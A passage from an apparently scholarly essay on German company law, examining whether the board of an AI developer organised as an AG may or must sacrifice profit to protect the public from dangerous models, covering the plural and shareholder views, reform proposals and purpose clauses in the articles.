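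The state has an obvious reason to want the company to take the test. But the duty of legality also makes the board answerable to the company itself, which would have gained from the breach, and that is odd if the company's interest is profit. Habersack, and later Fink and Oswald, conclude that the aim of profit cannot explain this duty, and that the state's interest in compliance has shaped the standard inside the company. Fink and Oswald also regard the state's interest in having its laws obeyed as a stakeholder interest like any other. If one such interest outranks profit, the standard cannot consist of profit alone.

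A supporter of the shareholder view can reply that the board in this example must take the safety test because an elected legislature required it. On this reading, public interests begin to count where the duty of legality applies, so they do not justify forgoing profit when no law requires it. Habersack himself distinguishes the state from other stakeholders, since the state can protect its interests by passing laws and they cannot.

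Fink and Oswald reply that passing a law helps the state only if companies obey it, and that the duty of legality secures this obedience inside the company. They therefore treat the state's interest in obedience as one example of the public interests that boards may consider, and deny that it excludes the others. This does not fully meet the objection. The example shows that an interest other than profit can belong to the standard. But that interest comes with a decision by parliament, and the AI company's board wants to act on a danger that parliament has not decided anything about.

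Bachmann proposes a broader principle, that a company should earn a return but not at other people's expense. He connects this with the economic idea that a business should bear the costs it causes, and he applies it, in principle, beyond what specific laws require. He considers it legally doubtful for a board to raise returns by squeezing customers, workers or suppliers without restraint, a strategy that usually fails anyway. Some lawyers derive the same idea from the duty of legality together with sections 134 and 138 of the Civil Code, which void contracts that break a statutory prohibition or offend good morals.

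If the principle is sound, it suits AI safety better than charity, because a company that holds back a dangerous model is declining to earn money by exposing others to a risk, while a company that donates to a hospital is helping people it has not harmed. But Bachmann combines the principle with a clear commitment to market returns, so his view is doubtful support for giving humanity's interests the same weight as shareholders'.

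### A right but no enforceable duty

Fink and Oswald derive a right for the board to consider social concerns (Berücksichtigungsrecht) from the constitutional clause and the supporting rules, even when doing so reduces profit. The board need not use this right, and directors have no duty they could be liable for breaching unless the legislature creates one and specifies what it requires.

They explain this result by the structure of Article 14. Its first paragraph protects property for the private benefit of its owners, so a share must primarily serve the shareholders. The second paragraph is too incomplete to enforce, and the lawyer Fritz Rittner called it a legal duty without a sanction. A court can use the second paragraph to decide how much freedom a board has, but could hardly derive from it how many months of testing an AI model needs.

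The board's right to serve the common good is wide because section 76(1) strongly protects the board from the shareholders. The clear outer limit is the board's duty to ensure the company's lasting profitability. An AI company that earns €200 million a year and gives up €50 million to delay a model would normally stay well within that limit. A start-up whose only product is the model might not, since a long delay could leave it unable to pay its developers. The courts' statements about giving up profit may set a narrower limit, and the Mannesmann judgment is an obvious difficulty.

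If property must primarily serve its owners, this version of the plural view does imply some ranking of interests, although the board may depart from it. This makes the view more cautious than its label suggests and, in practice, close to the moderate shareholder view. The remaining difference is that under Fink and Oswald's view, a board can defend its decision while admitting that it expected no benefit for the company, which it cannot do under the profit test as Grigoleit applies it.

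### How far the view prevails today

Recent sources describe some form of the plural view as the majority opinion. According to FAU's lecture notes, dated April 2026, the prevailing view is that the board need not try to maximise shareholder value. The notes add that the board must, and not merely may, weigh the interests of shareholders, employees and the common good whenever it exercises discretion. Fink and Oswald wrote in 2025 that probably most authors consider it lawful for directors to serve public concerns without a commercial justification, as long as the company's long-term profitability is not at risk. They add that directors still face considerable uncertainty, because the statute is silent and there is no clear case law.

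Fink and Oswald's estimate deserves some trust because both work at the Munich chair of Grigoleit, whose commentary takes the shareholder side. Mittwoch had earlier found an overwhelming majority for the plural view, though in an opinion that a campaigning organisation commissioned. These reports are hard to reconcile with Fleischer's impression in 2018 that the moderate shareholder view was gaining ground. He may have been describing a trend among specialists that did not last, or the camps may be hard to count because their moderate versions are so similar.

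Even some opponents accept that directors have this permission. Haubold denies that the Act sets sustainability as a goal for companies. He argues that an aim counts as such a goal only if it is backed by a company-law duty that shapes the whole constitution of the AG. But partly because of the legislative materials, he reads section 76(1) as permitting the board to take sustainability into account. Koch thinks the same materials clearly confirm that the old common-good clause still applies. By 2023 he was writing that the debate had moved from whether social concerns count to how strongly they should.

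Agreement among commentators matters more in Germany than it might elsewhere, because courts consult and cite commentaries, as the Federal Court of Justice did in Mannesmann. However, this agreement does not bind judges. The board of an AI company could rely on it to argue that its view of the law was reasonable, but could not point to a judgment in which a court accepted a net loss to a company for the sake of people unconnected with it.

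### When the choice of view makes a difference

Bachmann calls the debate between the two views a sham fight. Everyone agrees that the board must earn a profit and obey the law, and that it may consider the interests of outsiders whenever this benefits the company economically in a broad sense. The views differ only on measures that do not help the company even indirectly or in the long run, and Bachmann expects such cases to stay theoretical.

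Bachmann's discussion of examples shows that few actions bring the company no benefit. Jochen Vetter, a lawyer who would allow the board to act even without a benefit, suggests paying for a sick employee's medical treatment. Bachmann answers that the benefit to the company's reputation would justify even that, and that keeping a permanently unprofitable plant open would be a better example. The board of an AI company can defend most safety work on either view, including testing models for dangerous faults, paying outsiders to attack them and delaying a faulty release, because customers and regulators care about the same faults.

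Bachmann's prediction is less reliable when the board cannot describe a danger in public, or when a catastrophe would cause harm far larger than the company's own losses. The board may then have no honest commercial reason that outweighs the lost revenue. In that case the plural view lets the board give up the revenue, while the stricter shareholder view forbids it. Such cases may be rare, but outsiders have the most at stake in them.

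The right is also useful to a board that does have a commercial reason. According to Bachmann, Vetter mainly wants to give directors a margin of safety. If a court later finds the expected benefit to reputation too weak, a board with a right to serve the common good has a second defence. A board that holds the plural view would still be wise to record every commercial reason it can find, so that it has both defences. Fink and Oswald observe that a board that neglects public concerns seldom causes the company a measurable loss, whereas one that goes too far in serving them probably always does. Directors who want to avoid a claim for damages will therefore tend to use the right cautiously and act much as they would under the shareholder view.

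## The view that directors must weigh the common good, and proposals to write this into the statute

A right to serve the common good does not protect people outside the company if the board chooses not to use it. Some lawyers therefore hold that directors must consider the public's interests, and others have proposed writing such a duty into the Stock Corporation Act. On this view, if the board of the AI company legally releases a profitable model without discussing whom it might harm, it may breach its duty by that omission alone.

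### Weighing, making an effort and reaching a result

The weakest form is a duty to weigh public concerns in each decision. Fink and Oswald distinguish two versions of it. Under the procedural version, the board must find out how the model could harm outsiders, but may then give that harm as little weight as it likes. Under the outcome-based version, a court could also check whether the board gave the harm the weight it deserved.

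A duty to make efforts goes further than a duty to consider, because the board must work towards the goal. The AI company would need a real safety programme, though an accident would not by itself put the directors in breach. Critics usually object that a general duty to pursue the common good leaves unclear when the board must put it before profit. They argue that the legislature should resolve that conflict itself instead of leaving it to the board.

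The strictest form is a duty to reach a set result, such as climate neutrality by 2045. Fink and Oswald think this does not belong in company law's standard for directors, because that standard depends on what directors could know when they acted, not on how things turned out. They would leave fixed results to general legislation, which boards must obey anyway.

The dispute about the Stock Corporation Act concerns a duty to weigh the common good, but German law already contains stronger duties outside that Act. The Supply Chain Act, in force since 2023, mostly requires large companies to make efforts to address human rights and environmental risks among their suppliers. Haubold finds one provision in it that requires a result, the duty to take remedial action, and this applies only as far as is appropriate.

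### Who finds a duty in the present law

*Corporate Social Responsibility* (2026), a set of lecture notes from FAU Erlangen, counts a duty to weigh the common good as part of the prevailing view and derives it from the good of the company. The notes are teaching slides and cite no authors for this point, so they are better evidence of what students learn than of settled doctrine.

Vetter and Harbarth find that directors have only a right to weigh the common good, not a duty. Fink and Oswald agree that there is a right, but leave open whether there is also a duty without liability. Such a duty would be close to the one described in the Erlangen notes, which also prescribe no result. But according to the notes, a board that never raised the subject did something wrong, whereas on Fink and Oswald's view it merely did not use a right.

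The company lawyer Peter Hommelhoff derives a duty from sustainability reporting. A European directive of 2014 required large public-interest companies to report on matters such as the environment and human rights. Haubold explains how a duty could follow from this. The European legislature wanted public scrutiny to change how companies behave, and a board that has to explain its conduct every year can hardly ignore these matters when it makes decisions. *Unternehmerische (Klima-)Sorgfaltspflichten als integraler Konzeptionsbestandteil* (Peters and Verheyen 2023), an opinion commissioned by Germanwatch and two other environmental organisations, similarly treats climate duties as an integral part of existing reporting and company law.

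Most writers, including Fleischer, Koch, Habersack and Bachmann, deny that a duty to report implies a duty to act. Fink and Oswald also cite the German government's explanation of the bill that implemented the directive. Under the rules, a company without a policy on one of the listed topics could say so and give its reasons, so its board does not seem to be under a duty to have one.

Haubold, whose doctoral thesis had Hommelhoff as its first examiner, also concludes that reporting has not made sustainability a goal of the AG. But he asks a more demanding question than whether the board must weigh it. He wants to know whether sustainability now ranks equally with profit, and along the way he concedes a good deal:

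- To report on risks, the board first has to record and assess them. This is a real duty, though one to avert harm and not to promote a cause.
- The reporting directive of 2022 removed the option of explaining why a company has no policy. Haubold infers that the board must at least deal with the subject.
- Because a bad reputation costs money, the duty of care requires the board to consider sustainability before it decides.

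This amounts to a modest procedural duty, limited to companies that must report and to the topics they report on. It helps little with AI safety, which the statutory list does not name. Haubold's consistency objection also applies to Hommelhoff's argument. If reporting changed what directors owe, section 76 would set different standards for large and small companies, and no legislature has said it wanted this.

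Bachmann dismisses the whole debate, but his own position comes close to a duty. He regards generosity as optional but considers companies bound by his principle that they should not profit at other people's expense. In his view, this limit is part of the aim of profit itself, and courts can enforce it through the general clauses on good morals and unfair competition. On this reasoning, the AI company may have to consider carefully whether to sell a model that harms outsiders. It is unclear how far the limit reaches, since almost every product does some harm to outsiders and Bachmann does not claim that boards must avoid all of it.

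### Why a breach might have no consequences

Bachmann calls the dispute over a duty to weigh the common good pointless, because nothing would happen to a board that broke the duty. Suppose the AI company earns an extra €50 million by releasing its model early, criminals use the model to steal €80 million from strangers, and the company bears none of that loss. The company can claim damages only for the amount by which the breach made it poorer. Here the breach made it €50 million richer, so it has no claim, and the strangers cannot sue for a breach of duties that the directors owe to the company. The shareholders could refuse to approve the board's conduct at the annual meeting, or press the supervisory board to dismiss the board, but Bachmann expects them to enjoy the profit instead.

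If the release costs the company money, perhaps through lawsuits, directors who ignored an obvious danger are already liable under the ordinary duty of care. The new duty would add something only where the company gains and others lose, and in those cases the claim for damages fails.

Bachmann cites the civil code of the German Democratic Republic as an example of a duty that existed only on paper. It required enterprises to take the measures needed to keep pollution of air, water and soil as low as possible, but the country's environment was still in a terrible state. The comparison is a little unfair, since the state that wrote the rule also owned most of the factories. But it does show that a general appeal achieves little when companies have incentives to ignore it and nobody enforces it.

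Still, a duty can matter even if its breach gives rise to no claim for damages. A gross breach is a ground for dismissing a member of the management board, and many directors will put a subject on the agenda because their lawyers tell them they must. A duty would also help a board that wants to be careful, since shareholders could not complain that it considered what the law required. But this brings back the objection that a board with several interests to serve can excuse almost any decision, so a rule meant to discipline careless boards might do more to protect them.

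### Article 25 of the European draft

In February 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on companies' responsibility for human rights and the environment in their supply chains. Article 25 of the draft would have required directors to take into account how their decisions affect sustainability in the short, medium and long term, including the effects on human rights, climate and the environment. Weller and Fischer thought in 2022 that the draft would end the German argument over whether directors have a right or a duty to weigh the common good.

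Bachmann, however, concluded that Germany would not have to change anything, because draft Article 25 applied to directors "when fulfilling their duty to act in the best interest of the company". In his view, German directors already had to serve the company's interest, and doing so already meant considering the long-term risks. If he was right, a board could have complied with Article 25 by treating danger to strangers as a business risk, much as it would under the shareholder view.

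The final directive of 2024 does not contain the article. According to Fink and Oswald, the Council, which represents the member states, had it removed. Article 22 remained, and required companies to adopt a plan for the transition to a climate-friendly economy and to make their best efforts to carry it out. The removal left national legislatures free to choose between a right and a duty. It is weak evidence about the present German standard, since governments may have opposed the article because they disliked it or because they thought it unnecessary.

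The EU has since cut back the remaining rules. In December 2025 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a package that became law in early 2026. It limits the supply-chain directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. Sustainability reporting under the 2022 directive now starts at 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The package also abolishes the duty to adopt a climate transition plan.

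These cuts weaken Hommelhoff's argument more than his critics did. He derives the duty from reporting, so it cannot easily bind a company that no longer has to report. That could include an AI developer, since a few hundred employees can build a very powerful model. Anyone who wants the directors of such a company to have a duty to weigh the common good must now find that duty in the Stock Corporation Act or persuade the Bundestag to add it.

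### Proposals for sections 76 and 93

Reformers have tried to amend the statute for half a century. In 1972 the Ministry of Justice appointed a commission on company law, which spent years trying to define the company's interest. Its members agreed that directors must serve that interest and may be liable if they disregard it, but they could not agree on what it was, and their report listed seven opinions. A proposal to write the term into the Act did not win a majority.

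Later proposals specified what management should consider or pursue. The Sustainable Finance Committee, an advisory body to the federal government, wanted section 76(1) to require management in the enterprise's long-term interest "with appropriate consideration of sustainability goals". The German Trade Union Confederation wanted the section to name shareholders, employees, other groups connected with the enterprise and the general public. Mittwoch suggested sustainable value creation within planetary boundaries, the limits of what the earth's natural systems can bear. France and Britain already have provisions of this kind. Bachmann replies that Germany need not copy everything done abroad, and that a reference to planetary boundaries gives a board no practical guidance. Of these proposals, only the unions' would clearly cover people who are endangered by an AI model but have no tie to the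 company.

A reform group of the company lawyers' association VGR returned to the question in 2024. Fink and Oswald report that the group rejected any obligation on companies to adopt a social purpose and wanted to leave duties to achieve a specific result to public law. It proposed changing section 76(1) so that the board would consider public concerns, without prescribing the outcome. Weller reads the proposal as outcome-based, so experts already disagree about what "consider" would require. A court would face the same uncertainty, and a director's personal liability would depend on the answer.

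Some members of the group also wanted to amend the business judgment rule so that it would protect directors only if they had informed themselves about the effects on outsiders, including effects irrelevant to profit. Others objected that the rule exists to limit liability, not to teach good decision-making.

This amendment would at least give the duty a consequence, but an odd one. If the AI company's board never examined the danger to strangers, and the model then failed because a competitor sold a cheaper one, the directors would lose the safe harbour. They would have to prove to a court, judging in hindsight, that the launch was a careful business decision, even though the failure had nothing to do with safety. If the model succeeded commercially and harmed thousands of people, the company would again have no loss to claim.

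None of these proposals appears to have become law. The Erlangen notes still give section 76(1) in its old wording in April 2026.

### Weller's climate quota

Marc-Philippe Weller, a Heidelberg professor, tried to avoid the vagueness by starting from a figure. Weller (2024), in *Empfehlen sich im Kampf gegen den Klimawandel gesetzgeberische Maßnahmen*, wrote the expert opinion for the German Jurists' Forum (Deutscher Juristentag), a congress that debates law reform and makes recommendations to the legislature. He proposed a new section 76a for listed companies and companies with employee representatives on the supervisory board, which works as follows:

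1. The company must become climate neutral by 2045 at the latest.
2. The management board adopts a transition plan with an annual target for cutting greenhouse gases, which Weller calls the climate quota.
3. The company publishes the plan and the quota and gives reasons for them.
4. Directors are not liable if the company misses the target.

The Federal Climate Change Act sets the end point, so the board would decide only how to reach it, not how much climate protection the public deserves. Fink and Oswald like this because the board would not have to consider the climate in every small decision, such as ordering office furniture. It could make a few large changes or many small ones. Investors and customers who see an unambitious plan would put pressure on the company, so the quota relies on the company's interest in its reputation rather than on the board's altruism.

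The Forum discussed the proposal in Stuttgart in September 2024. Belke (2024), in *Nachlese zum 74. DJT*, reports that Vera Obernosterer, one of the three invited speakers, called both the quota and a shareholder vote on climate policy overregulation, because the European directive already required a transition plan. The programme of the Deutscher Juristentag (2024) lists Vetter as chair of the business law division and Habersack as a deputy. Both had also reported on the VGR group's work, so that year's two debates were not independent.

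The EU has dropped the transition plan since Obernosterer spoke, so her objection that Germany would be regulating the same thing twice no longer applies. However, a German quota would now burden domestic companies but not their European competitors. The Bundestag does not appear to have taken up the quota proposal.

### Whether AI safety could have a quota

The quota depends on three features of climate policy. Parliament has set a target and a date, companies can measure their emissions in tonnes, and a tonne saved in one factory makes up for a tonne emitted in another. Fink and Oswald doubt that the technique would work even for human rights in the supply chain, which nobody can reduce to a single figure. It looks even harder to apply to AI safety.

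The obvious target, that no model causes a catastrophe, would not measure progress or danger, because a company meets it every year until the year it fails. A legislature could instead cap the chance of a catastrophe, say at one in a million per year. Engineers treat dams and reactors in a similar way, but they have records of past failures and know how the parts behave. For a new kind of AI model, two honest experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand, and no auditor could tell which was right.

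Test results are easier to count. Suppose a company's model helps with 100 of 10,000 dangerous requests, and the next year a more capable model helps with only 50 of them. The failure rate has halved, but the new model's answers may be good enough to help someone build a weapon, which the old model's were not. Spending on safety is even easier to measure, but a spending target would reward the company for hiring people whether or not they found anything.

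A developer also cannot offset one model against another, because five harmless products do not make up for a sixth that helps people spread a disease. The climate quota is attractive to business because it lets companies choose between a few large measures and many small ones, but that freedom would be dangerous in AI safety.

The procedural half of Weller's proposal applies better to AI safety. A statute could require the board of an AI developer to adopt a safety plan, state in advance which test results would stop a release, and publicly explain any later change to those limits. Bachmann asks for measurable targets and clear conditions, and such a limit would be a clear condition, though it would not measure safety as a whole. But the board would set the limit and could choose a lenient one. Publication would also do less good than with emissions, because outsiders can judge a tonne of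 carbon dioxide more easily than a test, and the company may have good reason to keep the details of a dangerous result secret.

It is also doubtful whether such a rule belongs in the Stock Corporation Act. A GmbH can build the same model, and most of the authors cited here would prefer a rule for every developer, such as the EU's AI Act. Haubold gives the best counterargument. Multinational groups can often escape a country's environmental or labour law by moving the activity abroad, but company law governs the board's conduct wherever the activity takes place. This is an advantage when a German AG can train its model in one country and sell it in another, though the company could also move its seat.

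### A rule that protects directors who act

Fink and Oswald propose a different kind of reform. They argue that a duty would hardly change the minds of unwilling directors, and that the more urgent problem is the willing ones who hold back for fear of liability. They would therefore add a third sentence to section 93(1), which they call a social judgment rule. A director making an entrepreneurial decision would commit no breach under two conditions:

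- The director could reasonably assume that the decision made an appropriate contribution to social concerns.
- The decision does not impair the lasting profitability of the enterprise.

The draft lists human rights, the environment and climate, and "the ethical use of technologies" as examples of such concerns. It is the only proposal described here that mentions technology, and it would give the AI company's board something close to express permission to hold back its model. Some doubt would remain, because refusing to sell a technology is not obviously a way of using it. But the rule is not limited to these examples, and protecting the public from a dangerous product would presumably count as a social concern.

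The idea builds on an earlier bill from the Green group in the Bundestag, which would have protected decisions based on human rights, social or environmental standards to which Germany had committed itself under international law. Limiting protection to these standards would have given directors more certainty about which concerns count. Fink and Oswald reject the limit because treaties develop slowly and a company may want to act first. Their argument is strong for AI because a board may learn of a danger from its own tests long before any government does.

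Because the new sentence would be separate from the business judgment rule, the board would not need to present its concern for strangers as a commercial plan. It would still have to obey the law and respect any balance the legislature has already struck. A director also could not use the new sentence to favour a personal cause. If the chief executive delayed the model so that a friend's safety institute could earn a large fee for testing it, the courts could apply the conflict-of-interest principles they have developed for the business judgment rule.

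The profitability condition is the weak point for an AI company. As drafted, directors need only reasonably believe in the social benefit, but the enterprise's profitability must in fact be unimpaired. Fink and Oswald intend this, because critics of the Green bill had complained that it would protect even decisions that ruin the company. If a board delays its model by a year, reasonably expecting to keep its customers, and a competitor takes most of them with a riskier product, the delay has impaired the company's lasting profitability. The directors then lose the new rule's protection just when they are most likely to face a claim. Extending the reasonable-belief test to profitability would solve this, but it would sometimes protect a board that honestly misjudged the effect on profitability.

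## The view that such goals belong in the articles of association

On the fourth view, each company's shareholders should decide whether it pursues such goals, because a change to the Stock Corporation Act would apply to every AG, including those whose shareholders want only profit. If shareholders write AI safety into the articles, a board that holds back a profitable model can rely on their agreement instead of a disputed reading of section 76 or the constitution.

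### Why supporters of the shareholder view can agree

Supporters of the shareholder view object to directors spending the owners' money on aims the owners did not choose. This objection does not apply when the owners have chosen the aim. Friedman made this exception in his 1970 article, where he wrote that people might set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and that its manager would then aim to provide those services rather than make money.

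According to Fink and Oswald, the articles are binding because of private autonomy, the freedom to arrange one's own affairs by agreement. The people who provide the capital decide what the company should do with it. An ordinary board must pursue profit because those people agreed on that goal, so a different agreement can bind the board to another goal.

The Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, examined what a stock corporation's articles may contain in *Der zulässige Inhalt einer aktienrechtlichen Satzung* (2018). The governing parties had just promised to write economic goals, such as a larger market share for rail, into the articles of the state railway's companies. According to the research service, if the articles contain no public purpose, the board must serve the commercial interest alone and may not consider conflicting public interests,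 even if the state owns every share. Most commentators disagree, but this view shows why a cautious board would want a public purpose in the articles. If the research service is right, the AI company's directors may not accept a net loss for the sake of strangers unless the articles allow it.

The articles also bind people who become shareholders or directors later. The company has to file them with the commercial register, so investors can read them before buying shares and lenders can read them before lending. This partly answers Grigoleit's worry about creditors, though not for those who lent money before the clause existed. Consent is also incomplete when a majority adds a clause to existing articles, because the outvoted shareholders did not agree to it.

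### The company purpose

Shareholders can choose any lawful purpose for an AG. Fink and Oswald mention promoting the arts, fighting climate change and supplying the population with essential goods. A company can also combine profit with a public purpose, and the articles can rank the two. If the articles neither state nor imply a purpose, lawyers assume it is profit, because the Act's rules on distributing profits presuppose that aim.

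The purpose has the strongest legal effect of all the tools. A public purpose in the articles becomes part of the company's interest, which every body of the company must respect. The directors must therefore observe it even if this reduces profit. Section 82(2) already obliges the management board to stay within the articles, so the purpose clause does not have to repeat that obligation. A public purpose should also help a director who relies on the business judgment rule, because giving up revenue to protect strangers can plausibly be "for the good of the company" if protecting them is one of the company's purposes.

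The required majority is no problem at founding, because all the founders adopt the articles together, but it is the main obstacle to adding such a goal later. Section 33 of the Civil Code requires every member of an association to agree to a change of its purpose, and lawyers apply this rule to the AG by analogy. A single shareholder who objects or does not respond can therefore prevent the change. Fink and Oswald regard such a change as practically unthinkable in a company with many small shareholders. An AI company that wants a public purpose should therefore adopt it while it still has only a few shareholders.

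The unanimity rule also protects the goal once it is in the articles. If the founders give a single share to someone they trust, that person could block later investors from removing AI safety from the company's purpose. But section 40 of the Civil Code allows an association to replace the unanimity rule in its articles. If section 40 also applies to stock corporations by analogy, founders who want to keep the rule should make sure that no general majority clause displaces it.

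Sections 23(5) and 76(1) give a company wide latitude to adopt a public purpose. Section 23(5) restricts departures from the Act and allows additions only where the Act's rules are not exhaustive. The Act does not prescribe profit as the purpose, so choosing a different one is not a departure. The board also keeps its independence under section 76(1), because it still decides how to pursue the purpose.

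### The business object

Every AG must state its business object in its articles. The object describes the field and kind of activity, and the shareholders can use it to exclude particular activities. If an AI company's object is "developing and selling AI systems, except systems for autonomous weapons", the board breaches its duty by licensing a targeting system for such weapons to an arms manufacturer, however much the manufacturer pays.

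According to the research service, the board may not exceed the company's object or permanently fall short of it. A board that delays one model by a year is still developing and selling AI systems, but if it concludes that no powerful model is safe and stops selling them for good, it may be abandoning the business that the shareholders prescribed. Founders who want to leave that choice open could add safety research to the object, so that the company has another permitted activity.

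Changing the object requires a simple majority of the votes cast and at least three quarters of the capital represented at the vote. The articles may raise the capital majority for such a change but not lower it. If shareholders with 60 per cent of the capital attend, those with 45 per cent can make the change and those with slightly more than 15 per cent can block it. For a listed company, a change of object is difficult but possible, unlike a change of purpose.

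Because changing the object requires a lower majority, shareholders may be tempted to present a change of purpose as a change of object. Suppose shareholders holding three quarters of the capital vote to restrict the AI company to providing free safety tools to public authorities. Formally this describes a field of activity, but it would end the pursuit of profit, so it needs the consent of all shareholders. Outvoted shareholders may also be able to challenge an amendment under section 243(2) if it favours one shareholder's interests at the others' expense, for instance where a large shareholder owns the only institute that can carry out the tests the new object requires.

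Section 76(1) also forbids an object so detailed that the board has nothing left to decide. The more serious weakness for AI safety is that an object describes what a company does, while the danger of a general-purpose model often depends on how the company builds, tests and releases it. An object can exclude weapons or mass surveillance, but an exclusion does not help much with a model that can write both a school essay and instructions for a poison.

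### A clause that permits the board to act

Fink and Oswald name a third tool, a clause that authorises but does not oblige the board to pursue the common good or particular public concerns. They call the clause declaratory, which fits their view that the board already has this right. On the stricter shareholder view, however, the clause would allow the board to give up profit that it previously had to pursue.

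The majority required for a permission clause therefore depends on whether the board already has the right, which is the question the clause is meant to settle. If it does, the clause confirms existing law and an ordinary amendment is enough. This requires three quarters of the capital represented, unless the articles set a different majority. If the board does not have the right, the clause partly displaces profit as the company's purpose, and every shareholder would have to agree. Fink and Oswald report differing opinions on the majority for such commitments.

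The research service argues that the Act exhaustively regulates how the articles can set goals, so section 23(5) rules out direct goals outside the purpose and the object. It also considers substantive guidelines for business policy incompatible with section 76(1). The second objection applies much less to a permission than to an instruction, because a board remains independent if it may protect outsiders but does not have to. The first objection is harder to dismiss. The safest course is to put the permission into the purpose itself at founding, which avoids the questions of whether it may appear elsewhere in the articles and what majority would be needed to add it later.

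### How far shareholders may steer the board

Climate activists have tested these limits more than people concerned about AI have. Shareholders with 5 per cent of the capital, or shares with a nominal value of €500,000, can put an item on the agenda of the general meeting. FAU's lecture notes discuss a carmaker whose object is to make and sell "vehicles and engines of all kinds". A resolution telling its board to give up combustion engines would be void, but the shareholders may amend the object to exclude such engines. According to the notes, that amendment conflicts with section 76(1) only if it leaves the board no business discretion of its own.

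The notes treat a milder proposal more strictly. In 2022, shareholders of Volkswagen wanted the articles to require the board to disclose the group's lobbying in its sustainability report. The notes do not accept this as an addition in an area that the Act does not regulate, because the disclosure was meant to influence how the board behaves. They conclude that shareholders may not amend the articles to make the board take a particular action, except through the limits on its authority that section 82(2) recognises.

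The odd result is that shareholders with three quarters of the capital can end a carmaker's main business but cannot make the board publish a list of its lobbying activities. A supporter of the distinction can reply that shareholders are entitled to decide what business they own, and that the board would soon lose its independence if they could also regulate how it conducts that business. But the distinction leaves the validity of safety rules uncertain, since they mostly concern conduct. On this reasoning, "the company does not develop autonomous weapons" would be valid, while "the board publishes its test results before every release" might not be.

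Shareholders can pursue such goals in some indirect ways. The articles can contain rules of procedure for the management board, which could make one member responsible for safety and require the whole board to decide on major releases. With three quarters of the capital, the general meeting can also instruct the board to prepare the separation of a division into a new company. A polluting factory can legally be separated this way, but it still pollutes under its new owner, and a dangerous AI model would likewise be no safer.

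Some lawyers want shareholders to have at least the right to a non-binding vote. The Erlangen notes consider such votes void under current law and oppose changing it, partly because environmental questions divide shareholders more deeply than directors' pay does. Boards seldom ask for shareholders' views on their own initiative. When the notes were written, only two smaller companies had put their climate plans to a vote.

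### A railway and a zoo

The clearest example of an abstract goal in an AG's articles is DB InfraGO AG, which runs most of Germany's railway network and stations. The state-owned Deutsche Bahn AG formed it by merging two subsidiaries. Since January 2024, DB InfraGO's articles have listed eight goals for the common good. Fink and Oswald cite the eighth, the promotion of climate protection, as part of the company purpose. The transport ministry's draft in *Einrichtung einer gemeinwohlorientierten Infrastrukturgesellschaft* (BMDV 2023) linked this goal to a larger share of rail in total traffic, which gives the railway a more specific aim than "protect the climate" alone.

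The purpose still includes running the network as a business. According to a Deutsche Bahn fact sheet, the company does so with special regard to the common-good goals, but within the funding available. The federal government explained in *Verschmelzungsvertrag zur Gründung der Deutsche Bahn InfraGO AG* (2024), an answer to questions from the opposition, that the goals bind management and rank equally with each other and with profit. It expected the company to aim for less profit than before. The ministry had said in its slides that the clause "empowers" the board, which sounds more like a permission than a duty.

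When the goals rank equally, the directors must decide how to balance them if they conflict. The members of parliament had asked who would decide between competing goals and how the Bundesregierung would punish breaches. It answered that the company's bodies must find an appropriate balance, and pointed to planned performance figures and pay incentives, but named no sanction. The environmental organisation BUND (2025) criticised the goals as general and noted that management was left to make them concrete.

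The accounts do not show whether the clause has changed anything. According to DB InfraGO's *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, the company lost €209 million in 2024 and €392 million in 2025. But it had lost €1,634 million in 2023, before the goals took effect. Deutsche Bahn covers the losses under a control and profit-transfer agreement. There are no outside shareholders who could complain about lost dividends, and the constitution requires the state to ensure that the network serves the public. The example is therefore good evidence that an AG's purpose can include an abstract goal alongside profit, but we can infer little from it about how such a clause would work in a company that needs private investors.

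Charitable AGs go further, since tax law forbids them to distribute profits to their shareholders. Zoologischer Garten Berlin AG, one of the few in Germany, runs Berlin's zoo and offers its shareholders free entry instead of dividends. A company that only researched AI safety might also qualify for charitable status, because promoting science counts as a charitable purpose under tax law. A company that sells AI models in competition with others would be very unlikely to qualify for its main business.

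### A clause for AI safety

The founders of the AI company could include the following in its purpose:

> The company develops and sells AI systems at a profit and protects the public from serious harm that these systems could cause. The management board may delay or withhold a system to prevent such harm, even if the company earns less in the long run.

The first sentence imposes a duty, because it makes protection part of the aim that the directors must pursue. A board that released a model without examining whether it could cause serious harm would be ignoring half of the company's purpose. The second sentence permits a net loss that the company never recovers, which is the disputed case. Without the words "in the long run", a court could read it as allowing only temporary sacrifices.

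Even with this duty, the board could still decide either way. If it examined the danger and released the model anyway, it could say that it had balanced two goals of equal rank, as DB InfraGO's directors are allowed to do. The articles can rank purposes, so the founders could add that protection comes first in a conflict. But almost every powerful model carries some risk of serious harm, which the company could most surely avoid by selling nothing. A strict ranking would therefore need a threshold, such as a substantial risk of many deaths, and the board would still have to estimate whether a model reaches it.

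A clause that only committed the company to "AI for the benefit of humanity" would be too vague to bind the board. One board could hold back a medical model because it might help someone make a poison, and another could release it because it might help cure a disease. Both could cite the clause, and neither would have to act differently because of it. The draft above partly avoids this problem by naming the harm, the people to be protected and the measures the board may take.

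### The planned company with locked assets

American founders can choose the public benefit corporation, a company form for businesses that pursue a public benefit as well as profit. The German government is planning a different form, the company with locked assets (Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen, GmgV). The justice and finance ministries (BMJV and BMF) described it in February 2026 in *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*. It would be a separate legal form modelled largely on the cooperative, so an AG could not simply add the asset lock to its articles.

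The plan had not become law by late 2026. A motion in the Deutscher Bundestag called on the government to present a bill as soon as possible, and a press release of 3 November, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), still described the form as planned. Professional bodies disagree about it. The notaries' association welcomes the form (Deutscher Notarverein, *Rahmenkonzept des BMJV und BMF für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, 2026). The auditors' institute supports the aim but does not think it requires a new form (IDW, 2026). The German Bar Association warns that the lock would make financing harder and that its permanence is risky (Deutscher Anwaltverein, *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, 2026).

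The company would have to keep its profits, and members who leave would get back at most what they had put in. If the company closed, any assets left after it had paid its creditors and departed members would go to another company of the same kind or to the state. Neither managers' pay nor lenders' interest could be linked to profits. No later amendment or conversion could remove the lock on profits and assets. The ministries want to ensure that nobody's interest in a payout influences the company's decisions.

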